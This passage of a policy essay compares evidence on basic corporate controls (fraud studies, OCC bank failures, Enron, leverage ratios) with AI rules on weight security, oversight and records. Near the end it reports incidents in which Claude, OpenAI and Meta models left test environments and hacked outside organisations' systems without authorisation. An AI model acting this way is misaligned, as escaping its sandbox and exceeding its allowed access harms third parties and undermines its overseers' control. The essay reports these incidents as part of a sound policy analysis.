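- a "glass ceiling" that kept risk managers and internal auditors from reporting on dangers their superiors had created

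Several of the cases involve basic controls. Executives at Independent Insurance, a British insurer that failed in 2001, hid its losses with reinsurance contracts and then gave up the protection in side letters that the board never saw. The board of the company responsible for the Buncefield fuel depot, which exploded in 2005, met twice a year for a couple of hours. Other cases have little to do with such controls. Airbus, for example, lost billions of euros because the wiring in A380 sections built in different countries did not fit together.

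Atkins and colleagues did not rank the seven groups by how often each occurred. Their cases also include Enron and Société Générale, so they partly repeat the same evidence. They concluded that risk managers need a higher status and access to the board. This may well be true, but it also favors the members of Airmic, the risk managers' association that commissioned the work. The most important limitation is that they chose companies in crisis, and many other companies with passive boards and timid auditors may never have had one.

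An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 100 of a country's 10,000 companies fail, and investigators find that 70 of the 100 had no independent approval of large payments. Someone then examines a random sample of 100 of the 9,900 survivors. The table shows the results if 60 of the sampled companies also lacked the control, and if only 20 did.

| Invented example | 60 of 100 survivors lacked the control | 20 of 100 survivors lacked the control |
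|---|---|---|
| All companies without the control | 6,010 | 2,050 |
| Share of these that failed | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| All companies with the control | 3,990 | 7,950 |
| Share of these that failed | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Ratio of the two failure rates | about 1.5 | about 9 |

The 6,010 companies are the 70 failures plus 60% of the 9,900 survivors, and the other totals are calculated in the same way. Investigators who looked only at the failures would find in both situations that 70% of them lacked the control. But companies without it had a slightly higher risk of failure in one situation and nine times the risk in the other. If 70% of the survivors had also lacked it, there would be no connection between the missing control and failure. Even where the risk is nine times as high, almost 97% of the companies without the control survived.

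Counting survivors still doesn't prove that the missing control caused the failures. A reckless founder might refuse to let anyone else approve payments and also bet the company on one product. Adding an approver would fix only one of the two problems.

### Failed banks and healthy banks

The best comparison of this kind is old and mostly covers small banks. In *Bank Failure* (1988), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, examined whether management or the economy was to blame for the many bank failures of the 1980s. It compared 171 banks that failed between 1979 and 1987 with 51 that recovered from serious trouble and 38 that stayed healthy throughout. The OCC chose the last two groups to resemble the failed banks in size, location and local economy. It used examination reports and bank histories to rate each weakness as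 significant, marginal or absent.

These were the most common significant weaknesses in supervision and control at the failed banks:

1. Loan policies did not exist or staff did not follow them properly (81%).
2. Systems for ensuring compliance with the law and the bank's own policies were inadequate (69%).
3. Nobody properly controlled or supervised key officers or departments (63%).
4. The board lacked banking knowledge, or was uninformed or passive (nearly 60%).
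5. Systems for identifying problem loans were inadequate (59%).
6. One dominant person made the decisions (57%).

None of the healthy banks had a board with the deficiencies in item 4, so board oversight separated them very well from the failed banks. Missing paperwork was a less clear sign of failure, because many healthy banks had the same problem. OCC found that too many borrowers' financial statements were missing at 79% of the failed banks and, to its surprise, at 29% of the healthy ones. Adding the marginal cases raises these figures to 95% and 63%, which is much closer to the first column of the invented example than the 79% suggests.

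The economy mattered less than many people assumed. A weak economy was the only significant cause in just 7% of the bank failures. Although 73% of the failed banks operated in badly depressed local economies, so did half of the healthy ones.

Fraud wasn't the main cause either. OCC considered insider abuse, such as directors making deals with their own bank, a significant factor in 35% of the failures, and serious fraud in 11%. GAO's *Bank Failures*, which covers 184 banks that failed in 1987, reports insider abuse at 64% and suspected fraud at 38%, but it counts every reported instance, and regulators rarely thought that either had contributed significantly. OCC found inadequate supervision of key officers more often at failed banks with significant abuse or fraud (79%) than at the other failed banks (52%).

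OCC's results warrant caution. Its staff knew which banks had failed when they scored them, and it is easy to see a board as passive after its bank has failed. By its own account, OCC already had a "long-held belief" that management and directors were responsible for how banks performed. Many of the weaknesses it found were also simply bad lending, which segregation of duties does not fix. For instance, 73% of the failed banks had made loans that were too large for the borrowers to repay.

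The results also depend on what counts as a control. The OCC found significant weaknesses in the broad category of "audits, controls, and systems" at only 25% of the failed banks, compared with 90% for policies, planning and management. The figures were almost the same for banks that declined but later recovered. On a narrow reading, basic controls explain only a minority of the bank failures. However, the OCC classed poor supervision by the board and poor supervision of key officers as management problems, and both are failures of basic controls as defined here. On this broader reading, most of the failed banks had at least one control failure.

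OCC scored the banks that recovered twice, which allows a second kind of comparison. During their decline, 41% had significantly inadequate controls over key officers or departments. After recovery, none did. Comparing each bank with its earlier self removes many differences between banks, but other things improved too. The economy recovered in many of their areas, and their investors put in an average of $950,000 of new capital, about three times as much as investors in the failed banks did. When OCC judged that a chief executive lacked ability or integrity, 90% of the recovering banks replaced that person, compared with 76% of the banks that failed.

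### Accounting fraud and material weaknesses

For large accounting frauds, the closest equivalent is *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study sponsored by COSO. It covers all 347 cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged fraudulent reporting by a listed company in enforcement releases issued between 1998 and 2007. The median fraud involved about $12 million, and the total was nearly $120 billion, partly because it included Enron and WorldCom. The SEC named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both in 89% of the cases where it named anyone. Many of these people neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the SEC may prefer to pursue senior people. But ordinary employees and middle managers commit most everyday fraud, and the difference is too large for these caveats to explain fully.

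Beasley and colleagues ranked methods of fraud, not control failures. The most common method was improper recording of revenue, in 61% of cases, followed by overstated assets, in 51%. Theft of assets occurred in only 14%, so these were mostly cases of executives falsifying records rather than of theft.

The researchers then compared the boards of the fraud companies with those of similar companies that the SEC had not accused, and found surprisingly few differences. Almost all companies in both groups had an audit committee, which typically had about three members and met nearly four times a year. In the 1990s, the fraud companies had more managers on their boards, but that difference disappeared after the stock exchanges changed their listing rules. Changes of auditor were a better warning sign. Around the time of the fraud, 26% of the fraud companies switched auditors, compared with 12%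 of the others.

This seems to contradict OCC's finding of a very large difference between the boards of failed and healthy banks. One explanation is that OCC judged whether directors understood the bank and questioned its managers, whereas Beasley and colleagues took characteristics such as size and number of meetings from documents sent to shareholders, which don't show whether directors asked difficult questions. Hindsight may also have exaggerated OCC's result, and we can't tell from the data how much of the difference between the two studies is due to each.

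Auditors' opinions on financial controls were not much help in the 2010 study. Sarbanes–Oxley required such an opinion for a few of the fraud companies, and their auditors declared the controls effective unless the company had already announced a correction to its accounts. Beasley and colleagues warned that there were too few companies to support firm conclusions, and they could not measure how many frauds the requirement had deterred.

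*Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2017) addressed the question more directly and found that companies that reported material weaknesses were more likely to have a fraud revealed later. This can be true even if most companies that commit fraud had received a clean opinion. The reason for the link is less certain. Weak controls give managers an opportunity to cheat, but managers who care little about honest accounts may also neglect the controls. If the second explanation is right, fixing the reported weakness would leave much of the risk of fraud in place.

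### Absence or override?

In small frauds, controls were clearly absent more often than overridden. For large collapses, none of these studies establishes which was more common. A chief executive's involvement doesn't prove override, because an executive who makes a false entry at a company with no approval step hasn't overridden a control. The OCC's figure for loan policies doesn't separate the two either, since it combines banks that had no policy with banks that ignored theirs. In the table of five cases, absent controls outnumber overridden ones by 21 to 6, though every case except Société Générale includes at least one override.

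The most plausible pattern in large accounting frauds is that a senior person succeeds in bypassing an ordinary control because there is no effective check on that person. Such a case combines the override of one control with the absence of another, so which label to use is partly a matter of taste. Adding another approver would help only if the approvers could safely refuse or take the matter to a board that would act.

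### A tentative ranking

The studies measured different things, so ranking the controls requires judgment. A control ranks higher here if its failure was common and distinguished troubled organisations from healthy ones, and if the evidence comes from more than one kind of study.

1. **Review and supervision of people who can commit the organisation's money.** Its absence was a leading weakness in both small frauds and bank failures, and it was the control with the largest difference in ACFE's table.
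2. **Board oversight.** For large failures alone, this would probably come first. It ranks lower here because an independent audit committee went with only a small difference in everyday fraud losses, and because the visible features of a board say little about whether it does its job.
3. **Independent checking.** Surprise audits did well in ACFE's table and internal audit detected a fair number of frauds, but examiners rarely named a lack of checks as the main weakness.
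4. **Reliable records.** False records are the substance of accounting fraud. Incomplete records, however, were also common at healthy banks, so they are a weaker warning sign on their own.

The ranking leaves out limited access to assets and segregation of duties because none of the studies measured either one separately. Failures of both are probably spread across ACFE's "lack of internal controls" category and OCC's figures on supervision. The case for both controls rests on individual investigations, such as those of Barings and FTX, and on the reasoning that people can't steal assets they have no access to.

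## Do detailed rules weaken basic controls?

Weak supervision and passive boards may explain many past failures, but that wouldn't show that detailed rules make either of them worse. Rules might have that effect in four ways. Compliance staff and directors have limited time, and each new rule uses some of it. When a threshold is precise, people can design transactions that just meet it. Regulators can inspect documents more easily than conduct, so a company may put its effort into the documents. And if a completed checklist counts as a defence in court, a company has a reason to complete it even if doing so doesn't prevent failures.

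### Staff and board time

Complying with detailed rules takes a lot of work. *The dog and the frisbee*, a paper by two Bank of England officials (Haldane and Madouros 2012), gives figures for banks. The first international agreement on bank capital, in 1988, was 30 pages long, and the 2010 version was 616. British banks filled in about 150 entries on their regulatory returns in 1974 and more than 7,500 by 2012. According to one estimate the paper cites, complying with the 2010 agreement would require up to 200 full-time jobs at a mid-sized European bank.

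These banking figures measure cost and don't show whether anyone's attention moved away from basic controls. A bank that hires 200 people to fill in forms hasn't necessarily taken anyone away from checking trades, and some of the new staff may do useful checks. The worry is more serious for people whom a company can't easily add, such as directors. Suppose a board meets six times a year for four hours. If the law makes directors approve ten documents a year and each takes 45 minutes, the approvals use almost a third of their meeting time. The same could happen to the few engineers at an AI developer who understand how it stores its model weights. Attention can also drift from basic controls for reasons unrelated to the law, as it did among WorldCom's internal auditors.

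### Enron and the 3% threshold

Enron could leave its special-purpose entities and their debts out of its accounts only if an independent outsider controlled each entity and had put money at risk in it. The SEC's staff treated 3% of the entity's capital as the minimum investment.

In the invented example below, an entity buys $100 million of assets from a company. An outsider supplies a little of the money and a bank lends the rest. The company guarantees the bank's loan, as Enron often had to.

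| Invented example | Outsider invests $2.9 million | Outsider invests $3 million | Outsider invests $3 million, but the company promises to refund half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan | $97.1 million | $97 million | $97 million |
| Outside money really at risk | $2.9 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Meets the 3% minimum | No | Yes | No |
| Loan that the company must show as its own debt | $97.1 million | None | $97 million |
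| Company's loss if the assets fall by $10 million | $7.1 million | $7 million | $8.5 million |

An extra $100,000 from the outsider removes $97 million of debt from the company's balance sheet, but the company could still lose almost as much as before. If nobody discovers the promise in the last column, the accounts look the same as they do in the middle column.

The 3% threshold probably put more pressure on Enron's basic controls. It created a demand for nominally independent investors who would cooperate with Enron, and Andrew Fastow's partnerships met that demand. However, the threshold didn't force the board to waive its conflict-of-interest rule for him. Enron also failed to follow the threshold rule itself. It had to correct its accounts partly because Chewco, a partnership that an Enron employee managed, had never qualified for the exemption. The practice already combined a number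 with a vaguer principle, since the SEC's staff had said that 3% might not be enough in every case, but that principle didn't stop Enron either.

A precise number does make compliance easier to judge afterward. Once investigators know how much outside money was at risk, they can say whether the entity passed the test. If the test had only required a "substantial" investment, Enron's accountants would have had more room to argue that the entity passed.

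*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter on regulating frontier AI, gives the Volkswagen diesel scandal as another example of a company gaming a rule. Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions properly in laboratory tests but not on the road. Regulators needed to test the cars in ordinary driving, and a vaguer emissions limit would hardly have helped.

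### Simple and complex measures of bank safety

Haldane and Madouros also argued that complicated rules can be worse than simple ones at serving their own purpose. Their title refers to a dog that catches a frisbee without knowing physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. They tested the idea on bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first.

The simple measure, the leverage ratio, divides a bank's capital by its total assets. The complex one, the risk-weighted ratio, counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of capital, $50 billion of government bonds and $50 billion of mortgages. Its leverage ratio is 5%. If the bonds have a weight of zero and the mortgages a weight of 50%, its risk-weighted assets are $25 billion and its risk-weighted ratio is 20%. If the bank's own model then cuts the mortgages' weight to 25%,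 the ratio doubles to 40%, although the bank's capital hasn't changed. International rules agreed in 2004 encouraged banks to use such models, which might require a large bank to estimate thousands of numbers for its loans alone.

The main sample was about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis, 37 of them failed, meaning here that the authorities wound them up or had to intervene. Before the crisis, the failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. The leverage ratio still predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio after Haldane and Madouros controlled for economic and credit growth.

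In a second sample, of about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed, the ranking reversed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted which banks would fail, and the leverage ratio had no significant effect. Haldane and Madouros suggested that complex measures may work better for simple banks. Their other explanation was that American banks, which already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, may have bought riskier assets because that ratio does not account for risk.

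To test whether complexity helps with simple banks, they compared a model that used five indicators of a bank's health with models that used only one. They estimated each model on some American banks and used it to predict failures among others. With data from 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than every single-indicator model, and even worse than assuming that all banks were equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a model that used only a measure of liquidity. Complex models need a lot of data, and an elaborate formula for AI risk would have little, because there are few frontier developers and few disasters to learn from.

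The explanation about riskier assets weakens the case for simple thresholds, because it implies that banks found a way around a simple one too. It also casts some doubt on the main result. In 2006 many large banks outside the United States had to meet a risk-weighted minimum but no leverage minimum, so they had more reason to manipulate the risk-weighted number. The leverage ratio may have predicted failure well partly because fewer banks were trying to manipulate it.

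Readers drew different lessons from the speech. Responding on an economics blog, Kwak (2012) described a long-running dispute between people who think simple rules are easier to monitor and harder to game, and people who think a complicated world needs complicated rules. In the American Banker article *U.K.'s Haldane*, Rehm complained that many had misunderstood the speech, including the Wall Street Journal's editorial writers, who concluded that regulators didn't need more examiners.

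A minimum leverage ratio is itself a detailed rule, and neither ratio shows whether anyone supervises the traders. The results are a reason to prefer a few thresholds that are hard to manipulate, but they don't show whether thresholds weaken basic controls.

### Compliance as a legal defence

American law often treats a company more leniently if it had an "effective" compliance program, which may include a code of conduct, staff training and a complaints procedure. In 2003 the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that this leniency encourages programs that are largely for show. A company can easily copy the outward signs of a good program, and a court that examines it years later has trouble telling the copy from a good program. Honest companies then have to buy the same features, because without them they risk harsher treatment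 when an employee breaks the law.

Her clearest example is harassment law. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence in some cases of harassment by supervisors. The employer had to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct the harassment, and that the victim unreasonably failed to use the help available. Some lower courts then accepted a written policy and a complaints procedure as enough to prove reasonable care. In a 2002 case, an employer won with a policy, a complaints procedure that the employee hadn't used, and a two-hour training session.

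Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the kind of program recommended by federal sentencing guidelines, and none showed that it deterred lawbreaking. One found little relationship between the codes of conduct of 485 corporations and the actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980. Another found that companies with more of the recommended features committed more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law. The researchers suspected that companies adopted the features for show, though companies may also adopt them because they have already been in trouble.

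This is fairly good evidence that a program can look right on paper and achieve nothing. It is weaker evidence about basic controls, because the studies looked at things like codes and training and did not separately test limits on access or segregation of duties. Krawiec also blamed vague law more than detailed law, because companies and their advisers filled the gap left by "reasonable care" with a checklist. Haldane and Madouros's claim that complex rules make people act defensively has a similar problem. Their example is doctors who fear lawsuits and send patients to hospital unnecessarily, but a doctor accused of negligence usually faces a vague standard of care. In both examples, people seem to follow checklists because they fear liability, and they will write their own if the law doesn't supply them.

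Lawmakers can make such a defence harder to abuse. Under the Securities Exchange Act, brokers accused of failing to supervise someone can cite their procedures as a defence only if they carried out their own duties under those procedures and had no reasonable cause to believe that others were ignoring them. On its face, this rule would deny the defence to a manager who knew that the second approver never read anything.

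### The case for detailed rules

Vague duties are hard to enforce. Police can prove much more easily that a driver exceeded 70 miles per hour than that the driver's speed was unreasonable. If a law requires "adequate" security, a developer that lets hundreds of employees copy its weights can argue that its research depends on this access. The developer would have less room to argue if the law required a second person to approve each copy. Schuett and colleagues add that principles usually cost more to enforce than rules, because a regulator has to judge each case separately.

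Companies also want to know what the law expects, so uncertainty can produce more paperwork than a clear rule would. Krawiec describes how lawyers turned scattered court decisions on harassment into lists of measures presented as absolutely necessary, which their clients were willing to buy. Lawyers may have had a similar effect on boards. In 1996 a Delaware court said that directors could be personally liable if they failed to set up a system for reporting problems to them, but only for a "sustained or systematic failure". Some scholars think that boards greatly overestimated this risk on their lawyers' advice.

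Good intentions can also be too vague to guide anyone. Winecoff (2024) points out in *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron* that Enron's stated values in 1998 included "respect" and "integrity". She urges AI companies to turn their principles into specific practices and to reward the people who carry them out. Staff who get no credit for writing documentation, for example, will skimp on it.

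Some basic controls seem to have spread because detailed rules required them. After the stock exchanges changed their listing rules, companies accused of fraud no longer had more managers on their boards than their peers did. In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange approved a rule requiring every listed company to have an internal audit function, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act required management to report on financial controls. The rules made these controls more common, but that doesn't show that the controls worked.

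Other detailed rules prescribe a basic control directly. According to Schuett and colleagues, American biosafety guidance specifies for each level of danger how a laboratory should keep out unauthorised people and where it should put handwashing sinks.

### When should AI rules specify behaviour?

Schuett and colleagues think lawmakers should choose the level of detail separately for each requirement. They suggest asking how well people understand the risk, whether a particular behaviour clearly reduces it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the company's incentives differ from the public interest. They also suggest asking who should fill in the details. A regulator can usually update requirements more easily than a legislature can, but it needs enough expertise. Companies may dominate a private standards body.

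They applied these questions to nine practices from a British government paper of 2023:

| Practice | Suggested level of detail | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safety measures to a model's capabilities | Low | Experts disagree about which measures are adequate |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Low | Testing methods are immature |
| Reporting information about models | High | Regulators know what to ask for, and developers have reasons to withhold it |
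| Securing models, including their weights | Medium | Security experts know a lot, but attacks specific to AI are uncertain |
| Letting outsiders report vulnerabilities | Fairly high for ordinary software flaws | Software companies already have good practices |
| Labelling AI-generated material | Fairly high | Existing standards are adaptable |
| Research on AI risks | Fairly low | Experts disagree about priorities |
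| Preventing misuse of models | Low | Techniques change quickly |
| Checking training data | Low | Researchers don't fully understand the risks |

The chapter recommends starting mostly with broad principles and moving toward rules as good practices emerge. It combines this with close supervision by regulators and outside checkers, and suggests that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Without that supervision, the proposal would be much weaker.

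The recommendation assumes, among other things, that safety practices are new, that developers know more than regulators, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. They are also unsure whether developers' poor incentives justify detailed rules, since a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also exploit loopholes in a rule. American nuclear regulation shows the risk of relying on detail too early. Its specific requirements burdened power plants and failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and regulators later moved toward broader principles.

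The assumption that practices are new is much less convincing for basic controls. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model is dangerous, but independent approval, access lists and protected logs are old practices. The chapter gives security a medium level of detail because effective measures depend heavily on how a company implements them. That is a good reason not to prescribe particular software, but a weaker reason to leave open whether one employee may both approve and carry out a copy of the weights. By the chapter's own questions, a law could be strict on that point and still let the developer choose the technology.

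Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a similar middle position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want lawmakers to be able to change what a threshold measures, as well as its value, when technology changes. Their "trust but verify" approach combines published information with outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. This would address the worry about documents more directly than shorter rules would, because an evaluator or an employee can report that the documents are wrong.

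### When rules and controls compete

The evidence that more detailed rules generally make basic controls worse is weak. Neither the banking figures nor the studies of compliance programs compare similar companies before and after a detailed rule took effect. There is better evidence that companies build hollow programs when the law rewards the appearance of compliance, but vague laws can reward appearances too.

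A detailed rule is most likely to compete with a basic control when it takes up the time of the same few people who run the control and its paperwork has little to do with that control. Suppose a developer's security team has 100 hours a month for checking access to the model weights. If a new rule makes the team spend 60 of those hours describing its policies in a prescribed format, it has 40 left for the checks. If the rule instead makes the team spend the 60 hours listing every copy of the weights, matching each one to an approval and investigating the exceptions, the team is running the control as it complies.

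Even a rule of this kind can become a formality. The team might copy last month's list, or a senior manager might tell it to leave out an embarrassing exception. The rule is more likely to strengthen the control if someone independent of that manager occasionally searches the machines for unlisted copies, and if a company can't use the list as a defence when its managers knew it was false.

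## How much do AI rules say about basic controls?

Whether a rule competes with basic controls depends largely on what it requires. Four texts matter most for frontier AI developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and an accord that President Donald Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. All four mention at least one basic control, but they differ greatly in how much they require and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

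### Who has to comply?

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Large developers, on nearly the same definition | Companies that sign and whose models pose "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10^25 operations | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
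| Legal force | Binding since January 2026 | Binding from January 2027 | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | For breaching the Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | The European Commission, which has had the power to fine these companies since August 2026 | Nobody |

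For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $1 million for one violation of SB 53 and about $300 million under the European rules. Penalties for several violations in California could add up to more, but probably not enough to worry a company of that size. The powers to impose these penalties are so new that there is little record of enforcement.

Most of what follows about the safety framework in SB 53 also applies to New York's law. The legislature passed a rather different bill in June 2025, but the governor signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to SB 53. The main differences are that New York requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

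Companies can refuse to sign the European code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show another way that they comply with the AI Act. The Act itself requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most capable models.

### Access to the weights

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security. A developer could write that 500 employees have access to the weights and that all have signed a confidentiality agreement, and this would arguably satisfy the duty to describe its practices. It would break the law only if it didn't do what it had written.

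The European code goes much further. A signatory first has to name the kinds of attacker that its security should withstand, and these must include insiders. An appendix then lists the measures it should take for unreleased weights. Among other things, the signatory should:

- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights
- prevent copying to devices it doesn't manage, with an alert if someone tries
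- give access only to the people and software that need it, and review this at least every six months
- run background checks on people who could get access
- have independent outsiders review its security.

This is close to the procedure for copying weights to a second cluster described at the start, and it is the clearest evidence that AI rules do address access. The register makes reconciliation possible, and the six-monthly review applies least privilege. A signatory may use different measures if they achieve the same objectives, so the code can be specific about the control without requiring a particular technology.

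The code also requires signatories to send the Commission an initial report within five days of establishing that a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, has occurred. Unlike the duty in SB 53, this one applies even if nobody has been hurt.

### Boards and whistleblowers

SB 53 requires a framework to describe the "internal governance practices" that make sure the company carries it out. It doesn't require the board to approve the framework, or anyone independent of management to check it. Directors appear mainly in the law's whistleblower provisions.

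Under these provisions, a large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers. It must give whoever makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Under a rule like this, Enron would have had to share Sherron Watkins's warning with its other directors within three months. They might still have done nothing, and SB 53 leaves the investigation to the company.

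The law also forbids retaliation, but the protection is narrow in two ways:

1. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who notices that a colleague has copied the weights may not qualify, and a contractor doesn't.
2. The employee must reasonably believe either that the developer has broken the law or that it poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

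The second limit matters less than it seems to. If a developer promises in its framework to restrict access to the weights and then doesn't, it has broken the law, and an employee can report that without predicting a catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report lawbreaking, whatever their job. The omission of contractors is more worrying, because about a third of the tips in ACFE's fraud data came from customers and vendors.

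The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law. Bommasani and colleagues recommended both whistleblower protection and "safe harbors" for outside evaluators, which would shield them from legal trouble for testing a company's models. SB 53 doesn't include the safe harbors.

The European code says more about who should be responsible for what. It asks signatories to assign four tasks: overseeing the risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring the managers, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. The code suggests a board committee for oversight, and for assurance an internal audit function or an outside checker who reports to the board. To support and monitor the managers, it suggests someone who doesn't run the core business, such as a chief risk officer, whereas Nick Leeson managed both the trading and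 the office that recorded it.

The code is less strict about whistleblowing. It lists telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against them, as examples of signs of a healthy risk culture, so a signatory could try to demonstrate a healthy culture in other ways. An EU directive on whistleblowers partly fills this gap, because it has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

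### Records

Both texts require companies to keep records, but mostly about models. Signatories of the European code must keep documentation of a model's design, evaluations and safety measures for ten years after the model's release, and information about serious incidents for at least five years. SB 53 requires a developer that removes sensitive passages from a published document to keep the full version for five years.

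Such files would help an investigator learn what a company believed about a model's dangers, but they wouldn't necessarily show who had approved a copy of the weights or overruled the security team. The code's register of stored copies partly fills this gap for signatories. SB 53 requires no such register, and it doesn't stop executives from making decisions in disappearing messages, as Sam Bankman-Fried did at FTX. It also doesn't require companies to compare their records with their assets, as the Securities Exchange Act does.

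### The White House accord

The accord is the shortest of the four texts and the one most concerned with oversight. It fills two pages, one of which contains the signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). News reports give it different names, partly because Trump had decided the government should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Some call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the fullest account of its wording, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

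Besides Trump, Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company. Microsoft and Amazon, which also publish safety frameworks, did not sign. Each company committed to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning roughly whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
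2. An internal team with the power to make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

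Layers 2 to 4 are basic controls by any definition. WorldCom's internal audit unit and audit committee showed that such layers can work, but Enron's outside auditors and board reviews didn't stop Fastow's deals.

A more specific problem is in the first layer, because the other three only check the controls that the company has. The reported wording of that layer concerns what models can do and what they might get into, and doesn't mention who can copy the weights. The reports also describe nothing in the accord about record keeping or whistleblowers. A company could well decide that "robust internal controls" include limits on access to its weights. If it doesn't, its auditor could truthfully report that every control was working as intended while hundreds of employees were able to take a copy of the model.

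Mascellino connects the language about hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had reported similar incidents. Lawmakers and companies often write rules in response to the most recent failure, and so far no employee is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model.

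The accord also doesn't set a date by which the layers must exist, and the reports mention no test of whether an auditor is independent and no duty to publish the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense.

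Supporters saw this restraint as a strength. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Founders and investors in San Francisco were delighted with the hands-off approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. Amodei supported it with reservations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* quotes him as saying "we can win safely" if the companies and the president work together, but he also told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

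The main objection is that nobody can make the companies keep their word. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, made this argument two weeks before the signing, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*. He considered voluntary commitments a start, but thought that real safety would need enforceable standards and independent oversight. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that's right, OpenAI already had people who spotted the problem, but they lacked the power to make anyone act on it. The accord promises to "empower" such people, but lets the executives decide how.

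The objection is a good one, but the accord is weak for reasons other than its length. The Exchange Act's accounting provisions are also brief, but they have force because a regulator can sue a company for violating them. If Congress enacted the four layers with a similar duty and added access to the weights to the first layer, the resulting law could be shorter than SB 53 and do more for basic controls.

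### Counting the obligations

A rough count shows where most of the requirements lie. The table counts each obligation once, under the subject it mainly concerns:

| Subject | SB 53 | EU code | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight, including whistleblowing | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Records | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Model testing and risk reduction | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Publication and reports to government | 6 | 12 | 0 |
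| Other | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **21** | **32** | **5** |

Each numbered measure in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU code counts as an obligation. For SB 53, each of the ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover counts as one, as does each of eleven other duties, such as reporting incidents. For the accord, each of the four layers counts as one, as does the promise to hold meetings. The RAISE Act is not included because its provisions on frameworks largely repeat those of SB 53.

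The two longer texts, the EU code and SB 53, mostly cover things other than basic controls. Access, oversight and records together make up about a fifth of the obligations in the EU code and a third of those in SB 53. Four of the seven SB 53 obligations in these areas concern whistleblowers. Testing and reporting account for more than two-thirds of the obligations in the code and about half of those in SB 53.

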